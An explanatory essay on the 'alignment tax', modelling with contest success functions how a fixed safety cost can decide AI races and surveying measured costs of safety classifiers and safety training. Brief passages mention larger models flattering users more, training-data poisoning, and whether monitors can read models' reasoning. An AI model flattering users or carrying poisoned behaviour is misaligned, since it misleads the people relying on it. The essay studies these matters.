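# Why small alignment taxes may become intolerable when capability stakes grow

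## The argument and its terms

An alignment tax is the capability, money or time a developer gives up by making an AI system safe instead of building the unsafe alternative. Alignment here means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Several writers on AI competition argue that the same small sacrifice becomes harder for a developer to accept as the advantage from having the best AI grows. Taken far enough, the argument implies that a company that would willingly make a sacrifice in an ordinary market will refuse to make the same one when everything is at stake.

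Suppose two developers have equal talent, data and computing power, and sell to customers who together spend $10 billion a year. One puts part of its effort into safety, and its system performs 5 percent worse as a result. Suppose first that customers divide between the two products in proportion to quality. If the products score 95 and 100, the careful developer gets 95/195 of the market, or about $4.87 billion, instead of the $5 billion it would have earned with an equally good product. Its safety work has cost it roughly $130 million, under 3 percent of its revenue. It might recover that by charging slightly more for a safer product.

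Now leave both systems exactly as they are and let every customer buy the better one. The careful developer gets nothing. With equal systems it would have had an even chance at the whole $10 billion, worth $5 billion on average, so the 5 percent sacrifice now costs $5 billion, almost forty times as much as before. The safety work itself became no harder or slower. (The second market is a caricature, since real contests involve luck and the slightly worse system sometimes wins.)

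### Where the term comes from

Wiktionary's earliest recorded use of *alignment tax* is from a talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano at an effective altruism conference in August 2019. Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI. A user might want an AI that robustly tries to do what the user wants and is also competent, but these two goals can conflict. Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

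Yudkowsky had put the idea in terms of time in *aligning adds time*, which the EA Forum dates to February 2017. It compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One hurries where it can but is careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25 percent, while the other cuts every possible corner. Yudkowsky claims the careful project will normally take at least 50 percent or two years longer, whichever is less. The supporting examples come mostly from ordinary engineering. A space probe that nobody can correct after launch needs extraordinary checking beforehand, and NASA has produced almost bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the cost per line. So alignment could take the extra time in practice even if it is easy in theory.

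Later definitions are broader. The glossary of the forum LessWrong counts developer time, extra computing and lost performance as well as money. If there is no tax, an aligned system performs as well as any other, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. At the maximum tax, aligning the system destroys all of its performance, which leaves a choice between an unaligned system and no system. According to the glossary, the actual tax probably falls between these extremes. Some writers prefer the name "safety tax", which *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) defines as the marginal cost of deploying an aligned system instead of an equivalent unaligned one.

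In defining an alignment tax, the comparison with an unsafe alternative matters more than the exact wording. Even a large safety budget is not a tax if it improves the product by as much as it costs, because a rival that skipped the spending would gain nothing.

Christiano distinguished two responses to an alignment tax. Developers can pay it, or researchers can reduce it. According to the EA Forum, paying may mean persuading individual developers to pay the tax themselves, or coordinating a group of them to pay it together. Reducing it means prioritizing existing algorithms that people can already align, or making other algorithms easier to align. The argument about rising stakes is mainly a worry about how long anyone will keep paying a tax that research has not yet eliminated.

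### The argument in four steps

Put as a chain, the argument runs:

1. Making an AI system safe costs its developer something, and a rival that skips the cost gains a capability gap, meaning a lead in performance at that moment.
2. The developer on the wrong side of the gap is less likely to win.
3. The further the winner's payoff exceeds the loser's, the more each lost percentage point of the chance of winning is worth.
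4. Therefore a tax of constant technical size costs the developer more as the stakes grow.

Let t be the tax, V the winner's prize, and L the payoff to a developer if another developer wins safely. The stakes are V − L. The tax lowers a developer's expected payoff by the resulting drop in its chance of winning, multiplied by V − L.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) apply this argument to companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They reason that if a company could have used the resources it spends on safety to build a less constrained system sooner, it gives up a great deal by developing responsibly when being first is very valuable, even with a system that is not demonstrably safe. They add that the collective action problem is likely to be worse when winning the race is worth much more than losing it. In such a problem, all the companies would do better if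 all of them were careful, but each expects to gain by cutting corners.

Askell and colleagues also concede that first-mover advantages do not always exist. A company that enters late can use the leader's research for free and learn from the leader's experience of customers and regulators, and in some markets this outweighs the benefit of going first. There may also be no finishing line, only a continuing effort to stay ahead. They therefore present their work as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios, in which the first mover has at least a moderate advantage. Much of the later debate leaves out this condition.

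The US Department of War has adopted roughly the conclusion of this argument as policy. In a memorandum of January 9, 2026, the department's head called military AI a race for the foreseeable future and told commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (US Department of War, 2026). The memorandum contains no estimate of either risk.

*Off Target* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, quotes the same line, calls the urgency appropriate, and describes a commercial counterpart. Hundreds of billions of dollars in company valuations depend on visible measures of whose model is better, so managers find it hard to justify moving scarce staff and computing power to alignment. But CNAS also sees a commercial incentive to invest in alignment. National security buyers will withhold access and authority from a system they cannot trust,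 so poor alignment could limit what a developer can sell.

As that last point shows, a tax can cost more without becoming one that nobody will pay, so the fourth step does not establish the stronger claim that people often want from it. The developer compares the cost with the benefits of safety, which include customers who value it, avoided lawsuits, and a lower chance of an accident that wipes out the developer's own prize. If all of these benefits grow as fast as the stakes, the choice between safe and unsafe need not change. The tax becomes intolerable only if some of the incentives for safety grow more slowly than the prize, as a fine with a legal maximum does.

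### Three meanings of "the stakes are growing"

People say that stakes grow when the prize gets larger, when the loser's payoff gets smaller, or when a given capability gap has a stronger effect on the chance of winning. The third step treats these as one quantity. The last of them is an increase in the decisiveness of the contest. *Information Hazards in AI Races* defines a more decisive race as one in which small leads in performance produce larger probabilities of victory.

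Some invented figures illustrate the difference. At the start, the winner gets $10 billion and the loser gets $8 billion, and accepting the tax lowers a developer's chance of winning from 50 to 48 percent. Winning is worth $2 billion more than losing, so the two lost percentage points cost the developer $40 million on average.

| What changes | Winner gets | Loser gets | Chance of winning after paying the tax | Average cost of the tax |
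|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | $10 billion | $8 billion | 48% | $40 million |
| The prize grows | $20 billion | $8 billion | 48% | $240 million |
| The loser's payoff shrinks | $10 billion | nothing | 48% | $200 million |
| Decisiveness rises | $10 billion | $8 billion | 40% | $200 million |
| Both payoffs grow by the same amount | $20 billion | $18 billion | 48% | $40 million |

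In the last row, the prize has doubled, but the tax causes the same loss as before because the loser has gained as much as the winner. A booming AI market is therefore weak evidence for the argument unless it also widens the gap between the payoffs for first and second place.

Decisiveness acts on the second step of the chain, while the prize and the loser's payoff act on the third. When decisiveness rises, the same gap reduces the chance of winning by more, even if the money at stake stays fixed.

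In the case of the two developers, customers spent $10 billion in both markets but divided it differently. The leader's revenue rose from $5.13 billion in the shared market to $10 billion in the other, while the other developer's fell from $4.87 billion to nothing, so the prize grew and the loser's payoff shrank. Decisiveness was at its maximum in both markets because the better system always came first, but coming first was not worth much in the shared market.

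### Winner-take-all markets and decisive strategic advantage

Most of the extreme cases come from two ideas, an older one from economics and a newer one from AI safety research. The economic idea is that in a winner-take-all market, small differences in performance often turn into very large differences in reward. In an ordinary labour market, by contrast, a worker who assembles 101 widgets in a week earns 1 percent more than a colleague who assembles 100, an example from the encyclopedia entry *Winner-Take-All Society*. Frank and Cook, in *Winner-Take-All Markets*, trace the large differences to pay that depends on relative instead of absolute performance. Sport and entertainment are the traditional cases. The Darden School of Business' *When winners take all* (2014) adds Microsoft in computer operating systems and Google in internet search, which are closer to the way an AI company might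 hope to win.

A decisive strategic advantage is a much stronger notion. Askell and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for "complete world domination". The lead required depends on circumstances. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may require far more than the power to destroy, since the dominant party might have to be safe from every present and future attack. The argument about taxes does not strictly need so complete an advantage. Askell and colleagues note that their concerns also apply to an extreme advantage that falls short of Bostrom's definition, and they ask the reader to imagine a company whose tools for cyber attack and defence are more than a decade ahead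 of today's.

For a state that fears such an advantage in a rival's hands, avoiding defeat matters at least as much as winning. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* applies the argument to the United States and China and to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. It treats first place as nearly limitless in value and second place as fatal. In a normal market nobody builds a product with a 50 percent chance of exploding, but two governments that each fear the other's victory more than the explosion may both launch systems they know to be unsafe. Accepting such a high risk of ruin goes well beyond accepting a 5 percent tax, and it requires the governments to believe that losing to a rival would be about as bad as the disaster itself. A person could reject that belief and still accept the four steps.

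The word "decisive" has two senses here that are easy to confuse. A decisive strategic advantage describes what the leader can do with a big enough lead, while a decisive race is one in which a small lead largely determines who wins. A race for world domination could have enormous stakes but low decisiveness if luck governs which laboratory makes the crucial discovery. A 5 percent tax would then change the odds very little.

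### A large tax and a small tax that costs a lot

An alignment tax can be hard to accept because it is technically large, or because even a small one has large consequences. Technical size depends on the system and the alignment method. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) defines a tax rate from the geometry of a model's internal workings, treating safety and each capability as directions in the space in which the model represents information. The rate is 0 when the safety direction is at right angles to every capability direction, so that developers can improve safety without changing any capability, and 1 when any gain in safety requires a change in capability. The definition does not include rivals, markets or war, so a given model and safety method would have the same rate in a university laboratory and in an arms race.

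Yudkowsky's 50 percent extra development time is a large tax, and the usual commercial objection to taxes that large is that a rival that skips such safety measures will undercut a laboratory that adopts them. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* offers a sensible reply. A developer could reserve its costly, very safe systems for tasks that carry a risk of catastrophe, which make up less than 1 percent of the total. If those systems cost ten times as much to run and handled 1 percent of otherwise equal tasks, the average cost per task would rise by only 9 percent.

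In a market where developers share the customers, a reduction on that scale could make the tax tolerable. It helps much less in a winner-take-all contest, where a 9 percent handicap may be enough to lose. Rising stakes can also outweigh technical progress. Suppose that research halves the tax, that this halves the loss in the developer's chance of winning, and that the stakes grow tenfold over the same period. The developer's expected loss from using the safety method is then five times what it was before.

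## How a fixed safety cost becomes a capability gap

Whether safety work opens a capability gap depends on what the developer gives up for it. If a company with billions in the bank spends an extra $50 million on testing, its next model may still come out on schedule and perform just as well. But if the company takes the $50 million from a fixed computing budget, it has to train a smaller model, and a rival that skips the testing gets ahead.

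### Performance, money and time

Jan Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, divided alignment taxes into three kinds. A performance tax is how much less the model can do than an unaligned version. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, such as researchers' time, computing power and payments to the people who rate its answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to get a trained model aligned well enough to release.

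Leike measures lost performance by how much extra computing the aligned model needs to match the unaligned model's score. If it has to write two answers to every question and keep the better one, it takes twice as much computing to run, a tax of 100 percent. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, it averages 1.3 attempts per task, a tax of 30 percent. (Leike gives 40 percent for this case because he counts all four attempts as extra.) The method only works where more computing can recover the lost performance.

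Leike guessed that the development tax for InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, was between 5 and 20 percent of the cost of developing GPT-3. Most of that work would have been the same for a model ten times larger, so this tax can shrink as a share of the total while models grow. The delay also shrank, from about nine months to align GPT-3 to three months by the time Leike wrote, because OpenAI reused data and code. Leike warned against projecting that trend forward, because people will eventually struggle to judge what more capable models produce, and developers will then need new techniques and infrastructure.

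Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, considers the same alignment taxes in terms of competition. An AI system can compete on performance, on what it costs to build and run, or on the date it arrives, and which of these matters most depends on how the future unfolds. In one scenario, an AI that reaches a certain level improves itself so fast that its owner gains a decisive strategic advantage. A project whose system is twice as capable at half the price, but arrives 100 days later, loses. In another, AI agents take over the world economy gradually over several decades, so cost and performance matter but the date hardly does. In a third, powerful factions scheme against each other for almost a decade, and the quality of a faction's AI advisers is decisive while the advisers' price is a minor concern.

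A development tax is the easiest kind for a rich developer to bear, until it uses up something money cannot quickly replace, such as scarce chips or experienced researchers. A delay puts the developer behind immediately. The effect of a performance tax depends on which copies of the model it affects. A filter that screens customers' conversations makes the product more expensive, but the developer can leave it off when using the model for its own research. If safety training makes the model itself worse at mathematics, both the product and the research suffer.

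### Measured costs in 2025 and 2026

The best figures on filters come from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), a paper from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The paper tests classifiers, which are separate models that check conversations for attempts to extract dangerous information, for example about chemical weapons. The classifiers increased the computing needed to run Claude by 23.7 percent and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 real conversations.

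A year later, most of the extra computing was no longer needed. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave most of the checking to a linear probe, a simple calculation on internal signals the model already produces as it writes. For one openly available model, they estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per word or word fragment, compared with around 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe passes only the most suspicious traffic, roughly 5.5 percent, to a full classifier. The new system needs 3.5 percent of the old one's extra computing, and the people hired to attack it found serious weaknesses less often. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the remaining overhead at roughly 1 percent.

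The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports that the share of harmless queries refused fell 87 percent, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own implementation of the older design, it refused only 0.073 percent of production traffic, which would make the drop about a third. Very few customers would notice either drop.

Safety training can do much more damage. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) further trained s1.1-32B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. This took 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors, so the development tax and the delay were negligible, but the performance tax was large. Average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests fell from 63.4 to 56.3 percent when the examples contained long chains of reasoning, and to 32.5 percent when they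 contained a short stock thought followed by a refusal. The short examples improved safety more, cutting harmful answers from 60.4 to 0.8 percent of test questions, compared with 30.8 percent after training on the long ones.

Much of the loss seems to come from crude training data. One hint of this is in *Safety Tax*, where a different model, built from DeepSeek's R1, lost only about one point on one of the tests when its safety examples came from a close relative of R1. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes rewriting the safety examples to resemble what the model would have written itself. When the short refusals were rewritten this way, average reasoning accuracy was 30.2 percent higher than after ordinary training. The further the examples were from the model's own style, the more reasoning ability it lost.

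Other researchers change the training step, which adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) in the direction that most improves the target. An adjustment that improves safety may partly undo one that improves reasoning. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates both directions and, where they conflict, subtracts from the safety adjustment the part that works against reasoning. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) restricts safety adjustments to directions that leave the model's internal responses to ordinary tasks unchanged. It reports almost no loss on seven general tests, though Young notes exceptions in mathematics and coding.

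| Study | Model and safety training | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 32 billion parameters, long-reasoning examples | 63.4 | 56.3 |
| Huang and colleagues | 32 billion parameters, short refusals | 63.4 | 32.5 |
| Sun and colleagues | 7 billion parameters, conflicts removed | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| Sun and colleagues | 14 billion parameters, conflicts removed | 73.4 | 73.8 |
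| Sun and colleagues | 671 billion parameters, conflicts removed, one knowledge test only | 86.6 | 85.3 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, on different tests in the two studies, so only the change within a row means much.

Sun and colleagues overstate their results when they say their method effectively eliminates the tax. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score barely changed, but its score on one coding test fell from 39.8 to 33.7. It also refused 22 percent of harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones, up from 5 percent before safety training, even after extra training meant to prevent this. The method mixes reasoning problems into the safety training, while a rival could have spent all of that computing on reasoning. There may therefore still be a tax even when the model's score equals the starting model's.

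It is also uncertain whether these costs grow with model size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the computing needed to keep a model equally robust against attack rises in proportion to its size to the power 0.60. A model ten times larger would then need about four times as much defensive computing (between 2.6 and 6 times, given the statistical uncertainty). Training it would take at least ten times as much computing as training the smaller model, so defence would become a smaller share of the total. This result comes from small text classifiers, however, and may not hold for leading AI assistants. The paper also cites earlier findings that larger models flatter their users more and are easier to corrupt with poisoned training data, so dealing with those problems could take a larger share of computing as models grow.

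### How much of the tax research can remove

Young's tax rate, which measures from 0 to 1 how far safety and capability overlap inside a model, may explain why such different results are possible. Training can move the model only a limited distance from where it started. If the rate is r, a developer can get a share √(1 − r) of the largest possible safety gain without changing capability. That share is 97 percent at a rate of 0.05 and 71 percent at 0.5. Developers may therefore get most of the safety gain without losing capability, but have to give up a lot of capability to get the rest.

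Young divides the rate into two parts. The first arises because a model packs many unrelated features into a limited number of dimensions, so some overlap by accident. With 200 unrelated capabilities and 4,000 dimensions, this part is about 0.05. Doubling the dimensions halves it, but it does not shrink if the number of capabilities grows as fast as the model. The second part comes from the tasks themselves, and a larger model does not reduce it. For example, writing persuasively and writing manipulatively both require a good picture of what the reader believes, and a chemist's knowledge of reactions is also useful for making dangerous compounds.

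Young derives this from assumptions about how models represent concepts, and proposes measuring the tax on each task across models of different sizes to see which part dominates. The theory describes average behaviour, but Young expects the tax to be higher when a model has to withstand deliberate attack. Developers would want that kind of safety most in a powerful system.

### Safety work that pays for itself

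Young's rate is a squared quantity, so it is equally high whether safety and capability point in opposite directions or the same direction. When they point in the same direction, the tax is negative, so aligning the model makes it more useful.

InstructGPT is the best-known example of safety work that made a model more useful. People rated its 1.3-billion-parameter version above the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the task. Leike explains that a model is awkward to use straight after its initial training because it has not yet been trained to help. Training on human preferences made models both more helpful and less toxic, and companies adopted it for commercial as well as safety reasons. If all safety work had this effect, the argument about rising stakes would fail at its first step, because developers who skipped the work would have worse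 products.

But a rival can usually train its model to follow instructions and skip the training that makes it refuse. The tax is negative relative to raw GPT-3, but it may well be positive relative to a model that follows every instruction, including harmful ones, which is what a careless competitor would sell. Competitors also all adopt the safety methods that improve their products, so the methods still in dispute are mostly those that impose a tax.

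Training for capability also doesn't reliably improve safety as a by-product. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) examines whether training models on problems with checkable answers makes their written reasoning more informative to a monitor. Sometimes it does, but more capable models are not consistently easier to monitor. Qwen3-4B's reasoning became less informative as its mathematics improved, while in coding the two improved together. Training another model on instructions made its reasoning highly informative but substantially reduced its performance.

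### When 5 percent stays 5 percent

Suppose a safety method reduces the capability of every model a developer builds by 5 percent, and research cannot shrink that reduction further. If the developer otherwise improves as fast as its rival, its capability stays at 95 percent of the rival's, even after ten years.

If the method slows improvement by 5 percent, the gap grows. By the time the rival's capability has doubled n times, the careful developer's has doubled only 0.95n times, so the rival is ahead by a factor of 2 to the power 0.05n. (Capability here has to be something that can keep doubling, such as the amount of work a system does per dollar. A test score stops at 100 percent.)

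| Doublings by the rival | Rival's lead after a one-off 5% loss | Rival's lead with growth 5% slower |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 5% | 15% |
| 10 | about 5% | 41% |
| 24 | about 5% | 130% |

In calendar time the same slowdown looks modest. A programme that would have taken 18 months takes 18.9, so it finishes about a month late. What the month is worth depends on how fast the field is moving. If capability doubles every year, a month's progress is about 6 percent. If it doubles every three months, a month is worth 26 percent, and if it doubles every month, 100 percent. The safety work is identical in all three cases. (How far a month's lead changes the odds of winning depends on the decisiveness of the contest.)

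Most of the costs measured so far are one-off losses. A chatbot that refuses a few harmless questions does not slow the people designing its successor. As AI systems take over the research, the losses start to compound, because a weaker model does less of the work that produces the next one. As a rough guide, suppose research speed is proportional to the combined work of people and AI, and a safety method makes the AI 5 percent less productive. If AI does a tenth of the research, growth slows by 0.5 percent, and a rival that doesn't use the method leads by under 4 percent after ten doublings of capability. If AI does half the research, the lead is 19 percent, and if it does all of it, 41 percent.

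These figures are too low if the slower developer's models fall further and further behind as research tools, and too high if computing power limits progress more than research labour does. Automation could also speed up the doublings. A 41 percent lead that takes a decade to build up at one doubling a year would take ten months at one doubling a month.

Leike saw a similar danger in using AI to do alignment research, although a very high tax can be affordable there. If the research would cost 1 percent of a new system's development budget before tax, even a 1,000 percent tax raises that only to 11 percent. This holds only if the next generation's performance tax is not much higher than the current one's. Otherwise the handicap carries over from each generation to the next.

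### Copying and other ways to catch up

This compounding assumes that developers keep their progress to themselves, but in AI much of it reaches other developers. Published research spreads both capabilities and safety methods with a lower alignment tax. Niu and colleagues released their code, so any laboratory can try to reduce its tax in the same way.

A developer can also copy a rival's model through distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger one's answers. An expensive answer, once collected, can be reused in training many times. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation from November 2026, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records and finds the practice in mainstream industrial use. In one early case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had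 another OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. An earlier Reuters report, carried by MyJoyOnline, describes wide use of distillation by researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army.

According to NDTV, distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and it does not remove the need for advanced computing power. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too heavily leaves developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

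Attempts to stop copying provide some of the best evidence that it closes gaps. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports, citing unnamed sources, that safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed Chinese developers. Z.ai missed its November 2026 target for releasing its flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of these safeguards. By then, Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation campaigns.

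Fast followers don't always copy, though. The German broadcaster DW reported that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, rivalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on key tests, in some cases with far less computing power. Moonshot denies that distillation explains this and credits changes to the model's design. If Moonshot is right, a trailing developer can sometimes catch up with a better idea of its own, which would help a careful developer as much as any other.

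In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects blocked distillation to slow the updates between major releases, and restricted computing power to slow the flagship models themselves. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but The Business Times reports that the company expects gaps of 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. That would add at least six months to each generation, while a 5 percent slowdown would add about nine days to a six-month cycle. A safety tax of that size would make little difference between rivals with such unequal access to chips, and it matters most when developers are otherwise nearly equal.

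Copying also limits how large the gap can grow. Suppose capability doubles every year and a safety tax slows one developer's growth by 5 percent, which adds about 0.3 percent to the gap each month. If copying closes a tenth of the existing gap each month, the gap stops growing at about 3 percent, because copying then removes as much as the tax adds. If safeguards against distillation halve the rate of copying, the gap settles near 6 percent. If capability instead doubles every month and copying continues at its original rate, the gap settles at around 40 percent.

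The developers in the Chinese cases were catching up from a chip shortage or a late start, and none of the cases measures how fast a developer recovers from a safety tax. Copying may also weaken just when compounding becomes strongest, because distillation needs access to the stronger model's answers. A company that kept its best system for internal research and used it to build the next one would give its rivals nothing to copy until it released something.

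## How a small capability gap changes the chance of winning

A developer that is 5 percent behind its rival may be almost as likely to win, or almost certain to lose. Economists study this range with contest success functions, formulas that calculate each contestant's chance of winning from what all the contestants put in. Corchón's *The theory of contests* traces the field largely to the economist Gordon Tullock, who studied how people compete for political favours. In the paper's simplest example, two parties buy advertising before an election, and each one's chance of taking office equals its share of the total spending.

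Tullock's general formula adds an exponent, m, which measures the decisiveness of the contest. If two rivals have capabilities A and B, the chance that the first one wins is

A^m / (A^m + B^m).

When m is 0, each side has an even chance regardless of capability. When m is 1, chances are proportional to capability, as in the election example. As m grows without limit, the more capable side's chance of winning approaches certainty, however small its lead. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that the result can also stand for a share of a divisible prize. When m is 1, a developer with 95 percent of its rival's capability gets 48.7 percent of such a prize, as it did in the market where customers divided in proportion to quality. If the prize can't be divided, the developer has a 48.7 percent chance of winning all of it.

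### A 5 percent tax at different levels of decisiveness

Suppose two developers would be level without the tax, and one of them gives up 5 percent of its capability for safety.

| Decisiveness (m) | Careful developer's chance | Points lost | Rough estimate of points lost | Advantage from luck that one side exceeds half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.7% | 1.3 | 1.25 | 200% |
| 10 | 37.5% | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12% |
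| 20 | 26.4% | 23.6 | 25 | 6% |
| 50 | 7.1% | 42.9 | 62.5 | 2% |

The last column comes from treating m as a measure of noise, as Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya do in *Contest Functions*. Each side's performance is its capability multiplied by a random amount of luck, and the side with the better performance wins. When m is 1, luck gives one side at least a threefold advantage in half of all contests, so a 5 percent handicap hardly matters. When m is 50, the typical advantage from luck is smaller than the handicap.

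A tax of t lowers the careful developer's chance of winning by roughly mt/4 when the contest's decisiveness, m, is low. The developer's odds against its rival are (1 − t)^m. For a small tax these are close to e^(−mt), so its chance of winning is about 1/(1 + e^(mt)). That chance is one half when mt is 0 and initially falls at a rate of one quarter per unit of mt. At low decisiveness, doubling either the tax or m therefore roughly doubles the loss.

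The estimate is inaccurate once mt is well above 1. At m = 50, it implies a loss of 62.5 percentage points, but a developer with an even chance of winning can lose at most 50. The estimate is also inaccurate for large taxes. Giving up half of capability at m = 1 lowers the chance of winning by 16.7 points, compared with an estimated 12.5.

It assumes level rivals, too. A developer that starts 25 percent ahead at m = 10 has a 90 percent chance of winning, and the same tax lowers this to 85 percent, less than half the damage it does between equals. A developer that starts 20 percent behind loses just under 4 points at m = 10 and practically nothing at m = 50, because by then it has no chance to lose. Higher decisiveness therefore makes a small tax dearer for close rivals and can make it irrelevant for distant ones. (In a related model, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find that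 a very steep contest discourages a laggard from pushing on.)

### Counting the lead in months

Hirshleifer proposed a second formula, which uses the difference between the contestants instead of the ratio. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) applies it to AI laboratories and measures the difference in months. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by e^k, where k is the decisiveness. A head start doesn't change the odds if k is 0, but if k is very large, the first laboratory to arrive almost always wins the prize.

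Three laboratories that would finish at the same time each have a 33.3 percent chance of winning. If safety work delays one of them by a month, its chance becomes e^(−k) / (e^(−k) + 2).

| Decisiveness (k, per month) | Effect of one month on the odds against each rival | Late laboratory's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 7% worse | 31.7% |
| 0.5 | 39% worse | 23.3% |
| 2 | 86% worse | 6.3% |

The first value of k, 0.075, is Gan's. With it, even a full year's lead over two level rivals gives a laboratory only a 55 percent chance of the prize, since customers can switch to a later model. A 5 percent slowdown over an 18-month programme, or about a month's delay, would hardly affect the result. But Gan did not estimate k from a real contest. Gan assumed that racing laboratories put half their computing power into research, then chose the k that would make this their best choice given the model's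 other assumptions. Because the value was chosen to fit one scenario, it can't settle whether real delays have little effect on the chance of winning.

### Percentage gaps and absolute gaps

The choice of formula matters most when capabilities grow. Suppose two systems score 95 and 100, and both later improve tenfold, to 950 and 1,000. The odds stay the same in the ratio form because the gap is still 5 percent, but in the difference form the gap grows from 5 points to 50. If each point of difference multiplies the leader's odds by e^0.02, the trailing developer's chance of winning falls from 47.5 to 26.9 percent.

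Suppose both systems gain 900 points, reaching 995 and 1,000. The difference form gives the same chances as before. In the ratio form, the gap shrinks to half a percent, so at m = 10 the trailing developer's chance rises from 37.5 to 48.7 percent. Whether a constant tax becomes more dangerous as AI improves therefore depends on whether the absolute or the relative gap determines the chance of winning.

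Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived both formulas from basic assumptions about how a contest should behave. Jia and colleagues explain that the ratio form follows if multiplying everyone's effort by the same number doesn't change the chances of winning, and the logistic difference form follows if adding the same amount to everyone's effort doesn't change them. However, Cubel and Sanchez-Pages (2016), in *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions*, describe other difference-based formulas in which multiplying everyone's effort by the same number can also leave the chances unchanged.

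Hirshleifer uses war to explain when each form applies. The ratio form suits a clash on an open battlefield with full information and weapons that keep working, while the difference form suits contests with hiding places, poor information and tired victors, in which the weaker side may keep something. A side that commits nothing against an opponent that commits anything must lose under the ratio form, but under the difference form, with k at 0.02, it still has a 12 percent chance against 100 units.

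For AI, the two can be reconciled if capability grows by a steady percentage. A one-month lead then always gives the same ratio of capabilities, and k equals m times 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the number of months capability takes to double. If capability doubles every year, Gan's k of 0.075 corresponds to an m of only 1.3. If m is 10 instead, a laboratory one month behind two rivals that are level with each other has a 22 percent chance of winning with yearly doubling. Its chance falls to under 5 percent with doubling every three months, and to about one in 2,000 with monthly doubling.

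When progress speeds up, a safety method that takes a fixed amount of time becomes a greater risk to the developer, even if the contest is no more decisive. The risk from a method that lowers capability by a one-off 5 percent stays the same, as long as the chance of winning depends on the percentage gap. In a fast-moving field, testing that must take three months for every model is therefore a much bigger competitive problem than a filter that makes each answer slightly more expensive.

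Both formulas also assume that a third contestant does not affect the relative odds of the first two. This is doubtful when some rivals resemble each other. If a careful laboratory faces one equal rival and a second joins using the same method as the first, the formulas cut the careful laboratory's chance from a half to a third. But if the shared method might fail, it would fail for both rivals at once, so the careful laboratory's real chance would be between a third and a half.

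### What makes a contest noisy

An alignment tax reduces a developer's chance of winning by less when the outcome depends heavily on luck, as it does in some kinds of research. Jia and colleagues describe work by the economists Baye and Hoppe on a tournament in which firms pay for experiments, each experiment produces an idea of random quality, and the firm with the best idea wins. If one firm runs 95 experiments and the other runs 100, each of the 195 experiments is equally likely to produce the best idea, so the first firm wins 48.7 percent of the time, exactly as in the ratio form with m = 1. In a patent race with diminishing returns to research spending, the corresponding exponent is 1 or lower.

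Much higher values require luck to average out, as it could over a long series of small advances. Suppose that discoveries arrive at random, the careful laboratory makes them at 95 percent of its rival's rate, and the first laboratory to reach a given number wins.

| Discoveries needed to win | Careful laboratory's chance | Equivalent m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.7% | 1 |
| 100 | about 36% | about 11 |
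| 1,000 | about 13% | about 38 |

Chance largely decides a contest that depends on one breakthrough, while the faster team usually wins one that depends on a thousand engineering improvements. This assumes that each discovery is independent and that neither team copies the other.

The slower laboratory also has a better chance when there are several possible routes to success. Suppose there are four plausible approaches, only one of which works, and two laboratories each pick one at random. If both pick the right approach, the faster one always wins, and if neither does, they try again. The slower laboratory still wins three times in seven, or 43 percent, because in most rounds that produce a winner, only one laboratory has picked correctly. If both follow the same published recipe, the faster laboratory always wins.

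A developer may also have assets that the measure of capability leaves out, such as loyal customers or a larger supply of chips. Jia and colleagues give a version of the formula in which each side's term has its own weight. To cancel a 5 percent tax, a developer's weight must be 1.05 times its rival's at m = 1, 1.7 times at m = 10, and 13 times at m = 50. An asset that doubles the developer's odds would more than offset the tax at m = 10, but at m = 50 it would leave the developer with a 13 percent chance of winning.

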